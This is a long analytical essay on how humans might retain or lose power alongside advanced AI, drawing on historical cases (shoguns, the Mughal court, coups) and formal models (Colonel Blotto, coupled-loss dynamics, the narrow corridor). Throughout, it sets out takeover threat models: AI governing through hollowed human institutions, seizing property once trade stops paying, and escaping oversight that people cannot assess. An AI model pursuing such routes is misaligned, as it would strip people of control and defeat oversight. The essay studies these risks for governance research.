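This evidence has limits. Orbach points out that seven of the eight attempts Singh studied in detail took place in Ghana. Orbach also notes that plotters in Turkey seized a television station in 2016 and announced their success, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Every coup in the data also needed the cooperation of human soldiers.

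### Emperors without armies

In Japan, different people held formal authority and military power for most of seven centuries, whereas most coups are over within days. Between 1192 and 1868, with some interruptions, military rulers called shoguns governed the country while the emperors who formally appointed them remained in Kyoto, and no shogun ever took the throne.

The Japanese emperors' title was extremely secure, but they decided very little. In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba tried to overthrow the shogunate, lost within weeks and went into exile. The shogunate then gained a large say in who became emperor. By the early sixteenth century the court was so poor that one emperor waited 21 years for his enthronement ceremony. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, emperors performed rituals and granted court ranks. The shogunate limited their freedom even in these roles. In the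 1620s it cancelled awards of purple robes that the emperor had made to senior priests without consulting it.

The emperor's title mattered again when the shogunate weakened. In 1858 it asked Emperor Kōmei to approve a trade treaty with the United States, and he refused. Officials signed the treaty anyway, which gave the shogunate's enemies a common cause. In the civil war of 1868, some of the shogun's allies changed sides after his enemies raised the imperial banner. But the new emperor was 15 years old, and the leaders of the victorious domains made most of the decisions in his name.

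Orbach describes a later case in which an emperor did decide the outcome. In February 1936 junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and assassinated several leaders. At first the rebels' sympathisers among the generals were stronger than their opponents, and undecided officers were considering joining them. Emperor Hirohito then ordered the army to crush the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard himself. After that, no senior officer could support the rebels. Orbach presents this as evidence against Singh, who gives ideology little weight. Both may be right, since an officer who knew that his colleagues revered the emperor could predict what they would do.

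The Mughal emperors of India lost both their power and their title. In 1764 the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, defeated Emperor Shah Alam II and his allies. The next year he granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal in return for 2.6 million rupees a year, which it stopped paying within a decade. The Company captured Delhi in 1803 and put the emperor on a pension. He and his successors decided little beyond palace affairs, but the Company kept issuing coins in Shah Alam's name until 1835, long after his death, because his authority made the Company's rule look lawful.

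In 1857 the Company's Indian soldiers mutinied, marched to Delhi and asked the emperor, Bahadur Shah II, to lead them. He was over 80 and couldn't control them, but his name helped unite Hindu and Muslim troops who had few other leaders in common. British officials had already planned to let the title lapse when he died. After retaking the city, the British put him on trial, exiled him to Burma and ended the dynasty.

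In both countries the title was useful to the stronger party and to its enemies, who could rally people around it. One likely reason for the different endings is that the shoguns depended on the emperor for their legitimacy, whereas the Company could rely on the British Crown and Parliament. An AI that governed through human institutions would similarly have a reason to keep them until it had a substitute. People could keep their parliaments for centuries this way while deciding about as little as a Tokugawa emperor did.

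### Why weak states survive

Small countries are a more hopeful case, because they often make real decisions. Luxembourg sets its own taxes and writes its own laws, although any of its neighbours could occupy it within a day. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied how such states survive. About a third of the roughly 200 states that existed between 1816 and 2000 disappeared, and about three quarters of those deaths were violent. States between two rivals were especially at risk, because each rival feared that the other would take them first.

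Violent state death has been very rare since 1945. Fazal attributes this largely to a norm against conquest, which the United States had the strength and the motive to support. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. Nuclear weapons and changes in trade may also explain part of the decline.

Kuwait survived because stronger states defended it, so a similar norm would protect humans from an AI only if someone strong enough wanted to uphold it. Fazal also argues that when powerful states could no longer annex weak ones, they often replaced the weak states' governments instead. A country can therefore keep its borders and its seat at the United Nations while another state chooses its rulers.

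### When informal power cancels legal power

A legal right is worth less if people can cancel its effects by other means. In a 2008 model of elites and democracy, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish legal power, which comes from political institutions, from informal power, which people can get by lobbying, paying bribes or hiring armed men. A small elite wants economic rules that keep wages low, and the citizens want the opposite. Democracy gives the citizens more legal power, but this also gives the elite a reason to invest more in informal power.

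In the basic version of the model, the two changes cancel out exactly. Leaving out some details, the elite gets its way if

informal power it buys > citizens' legal advantage + luck

Here luck includes things like how well the citizens organise in a given year. The elite keeps buying power until one more unit would cost more than it is likely to gain. How much a unit gains depends only on the gap between the elite's informal power and the citizens' legal advantage. If democracy increases that advantage by 10 units, the elite buys 10 more to restore the gap. It spends more money but has the same chance of winning as before.

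The American South after the Civil War came close to this. Former slaves gained the right to vote, but white landowners used violence, and later obstacles to voting, to keep a cheap workforce.

The cancellation is exact only if the elite can buy as much power as it wants at a constant price. If each unit costs more than the last, or if the law limits what the elite can spend, democracy changes the outcome. The elite also has to be small, because in a large group each member would leave the expense to the others.

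These conditions aren't reassuring if AI systems or their owners are in the elite's position. A few companies could gain enormously from weaker laws, and they could use persuasive AI to influence people cheaply. People who lost legal power to AI could also try to make up for it with informal power, but they might have few resources left to invest in it.

### Law that humans and AI share

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that having a law all parties accept matters more than whether AI shares our values. In Mohseni's summary, people could live under such a law on retirement income from what they own.

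Many retired people have savings that younger people could take by force. Kindness helps prevent this, but so does self-interest. If the law allowed it, nobody's savings would be safe, including the takers' own. AI systems that used property law to keep the peace among themselves would have a similar reason to leave human property alone. They might also distrust partners who had just helped them rob a weaker owner.

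The argument depends on AI systems needing protection from one another, not on their caring about humans. A single dominant AI wouldn't need that protection, and copies of the same system might trust one another enough to do without human law.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights. An AI that owns nothing and can be switched off at any time has little to lose by attacking people, and people who expect an attack have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein argue that if AI systems could hold property and make contracts, both sides could profit from repeated trade, and each would have something to lose from a fight.

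The argument depends on how much the trade is worth. Suppose an AI earns 5 units a year from trading with people and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, so it values continued trade at about 50. It won't seize human property worth 40. If better robots reduce its gains from trade to 3 units a year, continued trade is worth only 30, and the AI does better by seizing the property.

The bargain fails once AI no longer depends on people, as in Mohseni's model. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans", so their proposal fits a period in which AI is dangerous but people are still useful to it. Even then, an AI that owned property could use it to gain the informal power that Acemoglu and Robinson describe.

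### Authority over something people can't assess

Humans might also keep the highest offices and delegate some decisions to a superintelligence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines an arrangement in which the AI has authority over one limited matter, such as checking treaty compliance. Human institutions control everything else, renew the AI's mandate periodically and can legally suspend it. Rost assumes that the AI tries to do its job, so the problems with this arrangement don't come from hostility.

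Rost judges the arrangement on six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, the ability of humans to correct or shut down the system, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience when something fails. Human institutions often meet these conditions reasonably well when the experts' advantage is modest. Legislators can compare inflation with a central bank's target, question its governor and eventually appoint a new one. Rome gave dictators full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC, and the people around him could have punished him if he had stayed in office.

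Rost finds that a superintelligence would fail four of the six conditions however people built it. Better institutions might fix two of them. Several AI systems that check one another would be more resilient than a single one, and independent courts could enforce the limits on an AI's scope. But those limits would be under constant pressure, because legislatures might voluntarily hand over one task after another as the AI performs better, or approve its actions after a crisis in which it exceeded its mandate.

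Rost thinks the failures of legitimacy and of freedom from domination need new political theory. People can't judge whether a decision is justified if they can't follow the reasons for it. A right to override the AI also does little to free them from domination if they can't use it in practice.

Rost's most useful point is that checks that normally work separately can fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly and still answer to legislators who can replace its leaders. But with a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination all depend on whether people can assess what it is doing, so losing that ability weakens all three at once.

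It would also weaken the coordination that Hadfield and Weingast describe. People can resist together only if they recognise a breach and expect others to recognise it too. If nobody could confidently say whether an AI's actions were lawful, people might never resist it together, even if many privately suspected a breach.

Rost acknowledges that the standards come from democratic theory, so a system that exceeds human understanding may fail them by definition. The reply is that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, so they aren't impossible to meet. But an AI's failure would still follow largely from how the standards are defined. If researchers could translate an AI's reasoning into terms people can follow, the problem with legitimacy would be technical. People can also judge some results without understanding the method, as patients do with medicines, although Rost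 warns that a superintelligence could influence the measures they use to judge it.

### Automated soldiers and the question of who enforces the law

Hume argued that even a sultan had to win over his soldiers, but a ruler with automated soldiers, police and tax collectors could ignore everyone's opinion. Coordination protects people only while rulers need many of them to carry out orders. The Soviet plotters of 1991 might have gone ahead with their assault on the Russian parliament if they had commanded obedient drones.

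One reply is that AI systems could refuse unlawful orders too. Suppose a coup needs at least seven of ten army units, and each has a 30 percent chance of joining. If the units decide independently, the coup gets enough support about 1 percent of the time. If one AI model runs all ten units and every copy makes the same choice, the coup gets enough support 30 percent of the time. This protection therefore depends on using systems that don't share the same flaws, and on preventing any one person from secretly changing them all. It works better against a human dictator than against AI systems that seek power for themselves.

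Mohseni raises another objection, about laws that still protect people after they have lost their leverage. That protection depends on whoever or whatever makes the AI obey. If another AI enforces the law, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the constraint is inside the AI, people have already succeeded in shaping what it will do.

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, law has no central enforcer. This suggests that a thousand AI companies could uphold property rights by refusing to deal with thieves, even if none of them cared about humans. But if they could do this without human help, their law wouldn't need to protect us. Courts in the American South before the Civil War, for example, enforced contracts between slaveholders while treating enslaved people as property.

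Excluding humans from property rights would be harder if their property were mixed up with everyone else's. If people owned shares in thousands of companies that AI systems also lent to and traded with, cancelling those shares could disrupt many AI systems' own business. But governments have taken property from particular groups without making everyone else's unsafe. Henry VIII seized the lands of the English monasteries in the 1530s, and the gentry who bought much of that land had a strong interest in defending their new property rights.

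The question could still be easier to answer if asked about the enforcer. An AI whose only job was to protect a register of property might need less concern for human welfare than one that ran the whole economy, and people could check the register against their own records. But this AI would have to be strong enough to stop every other AI from ignoring the register, and Rost gives good reasons to doubt that its job would stay narrow.

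## Contests on several fronts, and how a loss on one spreads to others

Humans could lose most of their wealth to AI and still keep control of their courts, so having several kinds of power seems to protect them. How much it protects them depends on how the contests over them are linked. Both sides have limited resources to divide among the contests, and what happens to a country's banks affects its elections.

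### Fronts that don't affect each other

The Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, is the standard model of a contest on several fronts. Two players each divide a fixed budget of force among the fronts without seeing the other's choice. Whoever sends more to a front wins it, even by a tiny margin, and each player tries to win as many fronts as possible. *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (2017) credits Brian Roberson with working out, in 2006, what each player can expect when their budgets differ. If there are *n* equal fronts and the weaker player has at least 2/*n* of its rival's budget, then

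weaker player's expected share of the fronts = ½ × (its budget ÷ its rival's budget)

If humans have 50 units, AI has 100, and there are ten fronts, humans can expect to win a quarter of the fronts. AI's best strategy is to send each front a random amount between 0 and 20, with every amount equally likely. Each unit that humans send to a front then adds 5 percentage points to their chance of winning it, so their 50 units win 2.5 fronts on average. Humans can guarantee this average by abandoning about half the fronts at random and copying AI's method on the rest. Mickelsen, in *Complexity and Conflict*, describes the same contrast, in which the weaker player leaves some fronts undefended while the stronger one defends them all.

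A player with a twentieth of its rival's budget wins none of ten fronts, because the rival can send twice that player's whole budget to every one of them. On a hundred fronts, the same player can expect to win 2.5 percent of them. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) models a contest in which the players can add fronts before it begins. The weaker player does so if its disadvantage is large enough, and the stronger player never does. This is an argument for spreading important decisions over many towns, companies and courts.

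However, the weaker player wins its share by being unpredictable, and it doesn't hold any particular front. If AI could predict where humans would send their 50 units, it could send slightly more to each front and win all ten. Under a lasting division, everyone would know that people run the courts and AI runs the factories, so the weaker side would lose the secrecy that protects it in this game.

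The game also assumes that a unit of force can be in only one place. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, consider investments that help on every front at once, such as a command centre. Better AI software is partly like this, since the same program can plan a lawsuit and an advertising campaign. If each unit of AI's force counted fully on every front, 51 units would beat humans everywhere, whether there were ten fronts or a thousand. But AI would still need chips to run the copies, and each chip can do only a limited amount of work at once.

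More fronts can also hurt the side that has to hold all of them. Kovenock and Roberson give the example of defending a country against terrorism, where losing one target may be enough for a disaster. Suppose that people stay in charge of a country only if they keep control of every essential institution, and that they have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping each one. Their chance of keeping them all is 73 percent if there are three institutions, but only 35 percent if there are ten.

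### Majority votes that never settle

Voting shows that extra dimensions can remove stability. If the only question is how high a tax should be, and everyone prefers rates closer to their own favourite, the median voter's favourite rate beats every other in a majority vote. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that with two or more dimensions there is usually no such winner, and a series of majority votes can then lead from any outcome to any other. A winner exists only if voters' favourite positions balance around a centre in a very particular way.

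Dividing money shows the problem because it has more than one dimension. Suppose three groups share $100 billion, and each votes for any proposal that gives it more than it has now.

| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33 | 33 | 34 | |
| First vote | 50 | 50 | 0 | A and B |
| Second vote | 51 | 0 | 49 | A and C |
| Third vote | 0 | 1 | 99 | B and C |

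A majority approved every step, and group C ended up with nearly everything. Whoever chooses the order of the proposals therefore has a lot of power, even without a vote. An AI that drafted a parliament's bills could have this power.

Voters who looked ahead would refuse some of these offers, and real parliaments are much less chaotic than the theorem might suggest. In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle attributed this stability to rules and committees, which often keep the dimensions separate by making members decide one issue at a time. If members' views on one issue don't depend on what happens on the others, each vote settles on the middle position.

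### Two areas that affect each other

Fronts are rarely as separate as they are in the Blotto game, because losing on one can weaken a side on the others. Coupling is the degree to which a loss or gain of power in one area causes losses or gains elsewhere. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why its strength matters. Let *x* be how far human economic power has fallen below its normal level, in percentage points, and *y* the same for political power:

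rate of change of *x* = −*ax* + *py*

rate of change of *y* = −*by* + *qx*

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which each area recovers by itself. The spillovers are *p*, from politics to the economy, and *q*, from the economy to politics. If recovery rates and spillovers are all positive, the arrangement is stable only if

*p* × *q* < *a* × *b*

A lasting economic loss of 1 point causes a political loss of *q*/*b* points, which in turn causes a further economic loss of *pq*/*ab* points. If *pq*/*ab* is less than 1, each round of losses is smaller than the last, and the losses shrink toward zero.

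In the table, people suddenly lose 10 points of economic power and no political power. Both areas recover at a rate of 0.2 a year, and only the spillovers differ.

| Years after the shock | Spillovers of 0.1: economic loss | Spillovers of 0.1: political loss | Spillovers of 0.3: economic loss | Spillovers of 0.3: political loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
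| 10 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 36.9 | 36.9 |

With spillovers of 0.1, the product is 0.01, below the threshold of 0.04, and both areas heal. With spillovers of 0.3, the product is 0.09. The economy starts to recover, but politics deteriorates and drags it down again. (The model is realistic only for fairly small losses, so it can't show whether something would stop the decline later.)

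After ten years of strong coupling, one number is enough to describe both losses. If the two areas had different rates, one loss might stay twice as large as the other, but they would still grow together. The single-scale view can therefore become true even when votes and money have no agreed exchange rate. With weak coupling, the two losses also become equal, but by then both are close to zero.

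Constant pressure can cause large losses even when spillovers are below the threshold for instability. Suppose competition from AI takes away 1 point of human economic power every year. Without spillovers, the loss settles at 5 points, where recovery cancels the pressure. With spillovers of 0.1, people lose about 7 points of economic power and 3 of political power. With spillovers of 0.19, just low enough for stability, they lose about 51 points of economic power and 49 of political power.

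Adding areas makes stability harder to achieve. With three areas, each spilling into the other two at 0.1, the system is exactly at the threshold, and with four, losses grow. The ecologist Robert May similarly concluded in 1972 that randomly assembled ecosystems tend to become unstable as they gain species or stronger links.

### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose control of civilisation without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI plotting against them. It has become the main reference on the gradual loss of human influence. The paper discusses the economy, culture and the state separately, then predicts that people will lose influence over all three.

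In each area, institutions serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of gross domestic product, so companies have to pay people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them.

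If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after them. People's deliberate methods of control will weaken too, since a strike achieves little if machines can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to what happens in states that live mainly on oil money and can therefore ignore their citizens. The comparison supports their argument, but not all oil states follow this pattern. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

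They also describe six paths along which power in one area affects another.

| From | To | How the influence works |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Culture | Companies advertise, buy media outlets and pay for art |
| Economy | State | Companies lobby, and rich people fund campaigns |
| State | Economy | Governments decide who can own things and which contracts count |
| State | Culture | Governments fund the arts, write curricula and ban some speech |
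| Culture | State | Public opinion sways elections and can start revolutions |
| Culture | Economy | Taste affects spending, and stigma can stop an industry from hiring |

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these paths, which we usually think of as checks and balances, carry harmful influence just as easily. A government can restrain a harmful industry, and angry voters can replace a bad government. But the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes.

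But tobacco also shows that recovery is possible even when the spillovers are strong. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and only about one in ten do now, after medical research, lawsuits and taxes turned both the public and the government against the industry. The recovery took half a century and depended on doctors, jurors and voters whom the industry couldn't replace.

Fixing a problem in one area can also make another area worse, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose most people lose their jobs and the government supports them with taxes on AI companies. Their incomes recover, but they now depend on a state that can fund itself without their taxes. People could respond by making the state more democratic, but AI's influence on public opinion would then have more effect on the state's decisions.

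These are good reasons to expect spillovers, but the paper doesn't estimate how large they are or how quickly each area recovers, so we can't tell from it whether the system is above or below the threshold. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how changes in one area affect the others, including how much AI takes part in lobbying. Nobody has yet used such measurements to estimate the coupling.

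Their milder scenario also shows that an area can flourish while its influence shrinks. Many Indigenous cultures in North America produce more elaborate art than ever and reach wider audiences, but they remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in the same position.

### Whether losses provoke resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this include only feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with little resistance, though people have historically organised against changes that hurt them. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

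In the coupling model, this objection is about the sign of *q*. If economic losses make people angrier and better organised, they increase human political power, so *q* is negative. The product *pq* is then negative, and the arrangement is stable however strong the spillovers are. For example, if *q* is −0.3 and *p* is 0.3, a 10-point economic loss shrinks to 0.3 points within five years, compared with 3.7 points if the areas didn't affect each other. Meanwhile, human political power is temporarily above its normal level.

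The criticism is somewhat overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it, and they think a government with enough AI could detect and stop protests before they had any effect. Both sides might be right about different periods. People can turn anger into power while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders, but if they wait until machines have replaced both, the same anger might achieve nothing.

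Resistance could also be very disruptive. Jedlička compares it to a bank run, in which customers ruin a healthy bank because they expect it to fail. People might react to advanced AI before it arrives, and their reactions could change society more than the technology does. Jedlička calls this a social singularity. It could lead to sensible laws, but also to violence or a backlash that puts a dictator in power.

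The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different doubt in 2025, asking why AI wouldn't be decentralised, with many checks and balances and plenty of human owners. Ownership would certainly slow the loss of economic power. But owners compete, and those who let their AI systems act without waiting for approval may do better. An owner could then keep the profits while making fewer and fewer decisions.

Later work has looked for specific ways that one loss leads to another. Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy, breaks democratic institutions and destroys social ties, so that human productivity collapses. Economic changes thus damage society, and that damage harms the economy in turn. Carvalho considers the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent. *Policy myopia as a mechanism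 of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) focuses on short-sighted government. Short-sightedness would plausibly lower the recovery rate, since repairs cost money now and their benefits may come after the next election.

In 2026 people who study the concentration of power also started to analyze the danger using Mann's four sources of power. AI could move income from workers to the owners of capital, replace soldiers with drones and outcompete people for attention. Wealth, force and persuasion can each produce political power, so they tend to turn into it. This analysis assumes that AI does what its operators want, so the winners are a small group of people.

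Losses can keep causing further losses only because influence flows out of politics as well as into it, since governments set taxes, command armies and regulate the media. This loop makes politics an especially useful place to defend. In the unstable case in the table, raising the recovery rate of politics alone from 0.2 to 0.5 makes both areas stable, because the threshold rises from 0.04 to 0.10.

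### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson are more hopeful about rivalry. In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, they argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and roughly balanced. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2022) models this with two players, society and an elite that controls the state. Each player has a stock of capacity, such as tax offices for the elite and unions for society, which declines unless that player keeps investing in it.

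As in Papazyan's model, both players have the most reason to invest when they are evenly matched, and less once one is far ahead. Capacity also takes more resources to build from a low level, so a player that has lost nearly everything has trouble rebuilding.

If the players care mostly about the present, the model has three stable outcomes. Both players reach full strength, the elite dominates a powerless society, or society is strong enough to prevent a working state. A simplified version shows how small differences can change the outcome. Suppose both players gain 2 points a year, up to a maximum of 100, while the gap between them is less than 30, and both lose 2 a year when it is larger. A player that reaches zero can't start again.

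| State at the start | Society at the start | State at the end | Society at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 85 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 15 | 55 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 | 55 | 100 | 100 |

Giving the state 15 more points ruins the country in the first row but rescues the one in the third. The despotic state also ends up much weaker than the balanced one because it has no rival to keep up with.

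Acemoglu and Robinson think war had both effects in early modern Europe. The threat from the Habsburgs pushed the self-governing Swiss cantons to build stronger common institutions. In Prussia, the devastation of the Thirty Years' War helped the ruler build an army and a tax service that the local assemblies couldn't control, and by 1659 the assemblies dealt only with local matters. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that taxes were about 10 percent of national income in Switzerland in 1860 and 5 percent in Prussia, which fits their prediction about strength. But they infer most of the Swiss figure from how much local governments collected a century or more later.

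If both players care enough about the future, the balanced outcome is the only stable one, and they reach it from any starting point. So a patient, ambitious rival doesn't always destroy a balance. The model measures both players' capacity in the same units, which makes it another case where a single scale is compatible with a stable division.

Applying this result directly to humans and AI would be risky, though, because both players in the model have the same maximum capacity and fairly similar costs. If AI's maximum kept rising while people's stayed the same, the gap could grow until people gave up investing, even if the two had been evenly matched for years.

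Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, use the corridor to examine how human-level AI would affect the balance between states and citizens. AI could give governments much better surveillance and replace officials who now use their own judgement, which would push a country towards despotism. It could also make companies and other private groups so capable that governments lose their authority. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, institutions that keep people in charge of important decisions, and new ways for citizens to take part in government.

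According to the corridor model, the same technology could help one country and harm another. Better surveillance might help a weak state stop armed gangs, while a strong state might use it to crush its opponents. But AI is mainly a tool in this analysis, and a balance of power could also survive in a form that excludes people. An automated government and a group of automated companies might keep each other in check for centuries while citizens had no influence over either.

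It is also hard to tell how close a country is to the edge of the corridor. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four language models score the power of state and society in twelve countries, usually decade by decade. The models placed most countries roughly where Acemoglu and Robinson would. But for most countries, changes in the state's score were almost uncorrelated with changes in an expert index. This may be because the index measures control over territory, which hardly changes in established states. The boundaries of the corridor on Songhori's charts are only illustrative, so even perfect scores wouldn't show how large a shock a country could survive.

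### What has kept the areas apart

Much of the separation between kinds of power comes from deliberate rules. The secret ballot, for example, makes it harder to turn money into votes, because a buyer can't check how the seller voted. Civil service exams make it harder to turn political office into jobs for friends, and many countries ban serving military officers from politics. AI could weaken some of these rules without anyone repealing them. If it could predict people's votes accurately from their other behaviour, the secret ballot would hide less.

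Automated soldiers would remove the need for many people's cooperation. That need also makes it harder to use one kind of power to gain another. A president who wants to control the news needs editors and reporters, and many of them may refuse. If obedient AI systems did their jobs, the president could much more easily use political office to spread propaganda.

Different areas have also needed different skills. A successful general usually knows little about running a bank, so winning in one area hasn't automatically prepared anyone to win in another. A general-purpose AI could work in both areas. If the same few models advised banks, ministries and newspapers, one flaw or hidden loyalty could affect them all at once, even if nothing spread from one institution to another. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies with large investments in advanced AI already own most of the largest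 social media sites.

Bureaucratic slowness is a less obvious barrier. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used AI to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that some of the firms it identified didn't exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. Such delays waste public money, but they also keep a government from immediately turning everything it knows into power over its citizens.

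AI could make the areas less stable if it speeds up spillovers more than recovery. In the table, tripling the spillovers from 0.1 to 0.3 without changing the recovery rates turns the stable case into the unstable one. An unequal speedup like this seems quite possible, since companies can adopt a new model in a day, while elections still happen every few years and major court cases still take several years. If AI doubled both the spillovers and the recovery rates, the areas would be no less stable than before.

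AI could strengthen the barriers too. It could help courts clear their backlogs, which would speed up recovery, or let auditors examine every government contract instead of a small sample. Designers could also require several people to approve an AI's most important actions.

All of these protections sacrifice some value, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a restriction sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it. A country that required human approval for every large loan and every military order might keep its different kinds of power separate but still fall behind countries that didn't require it.
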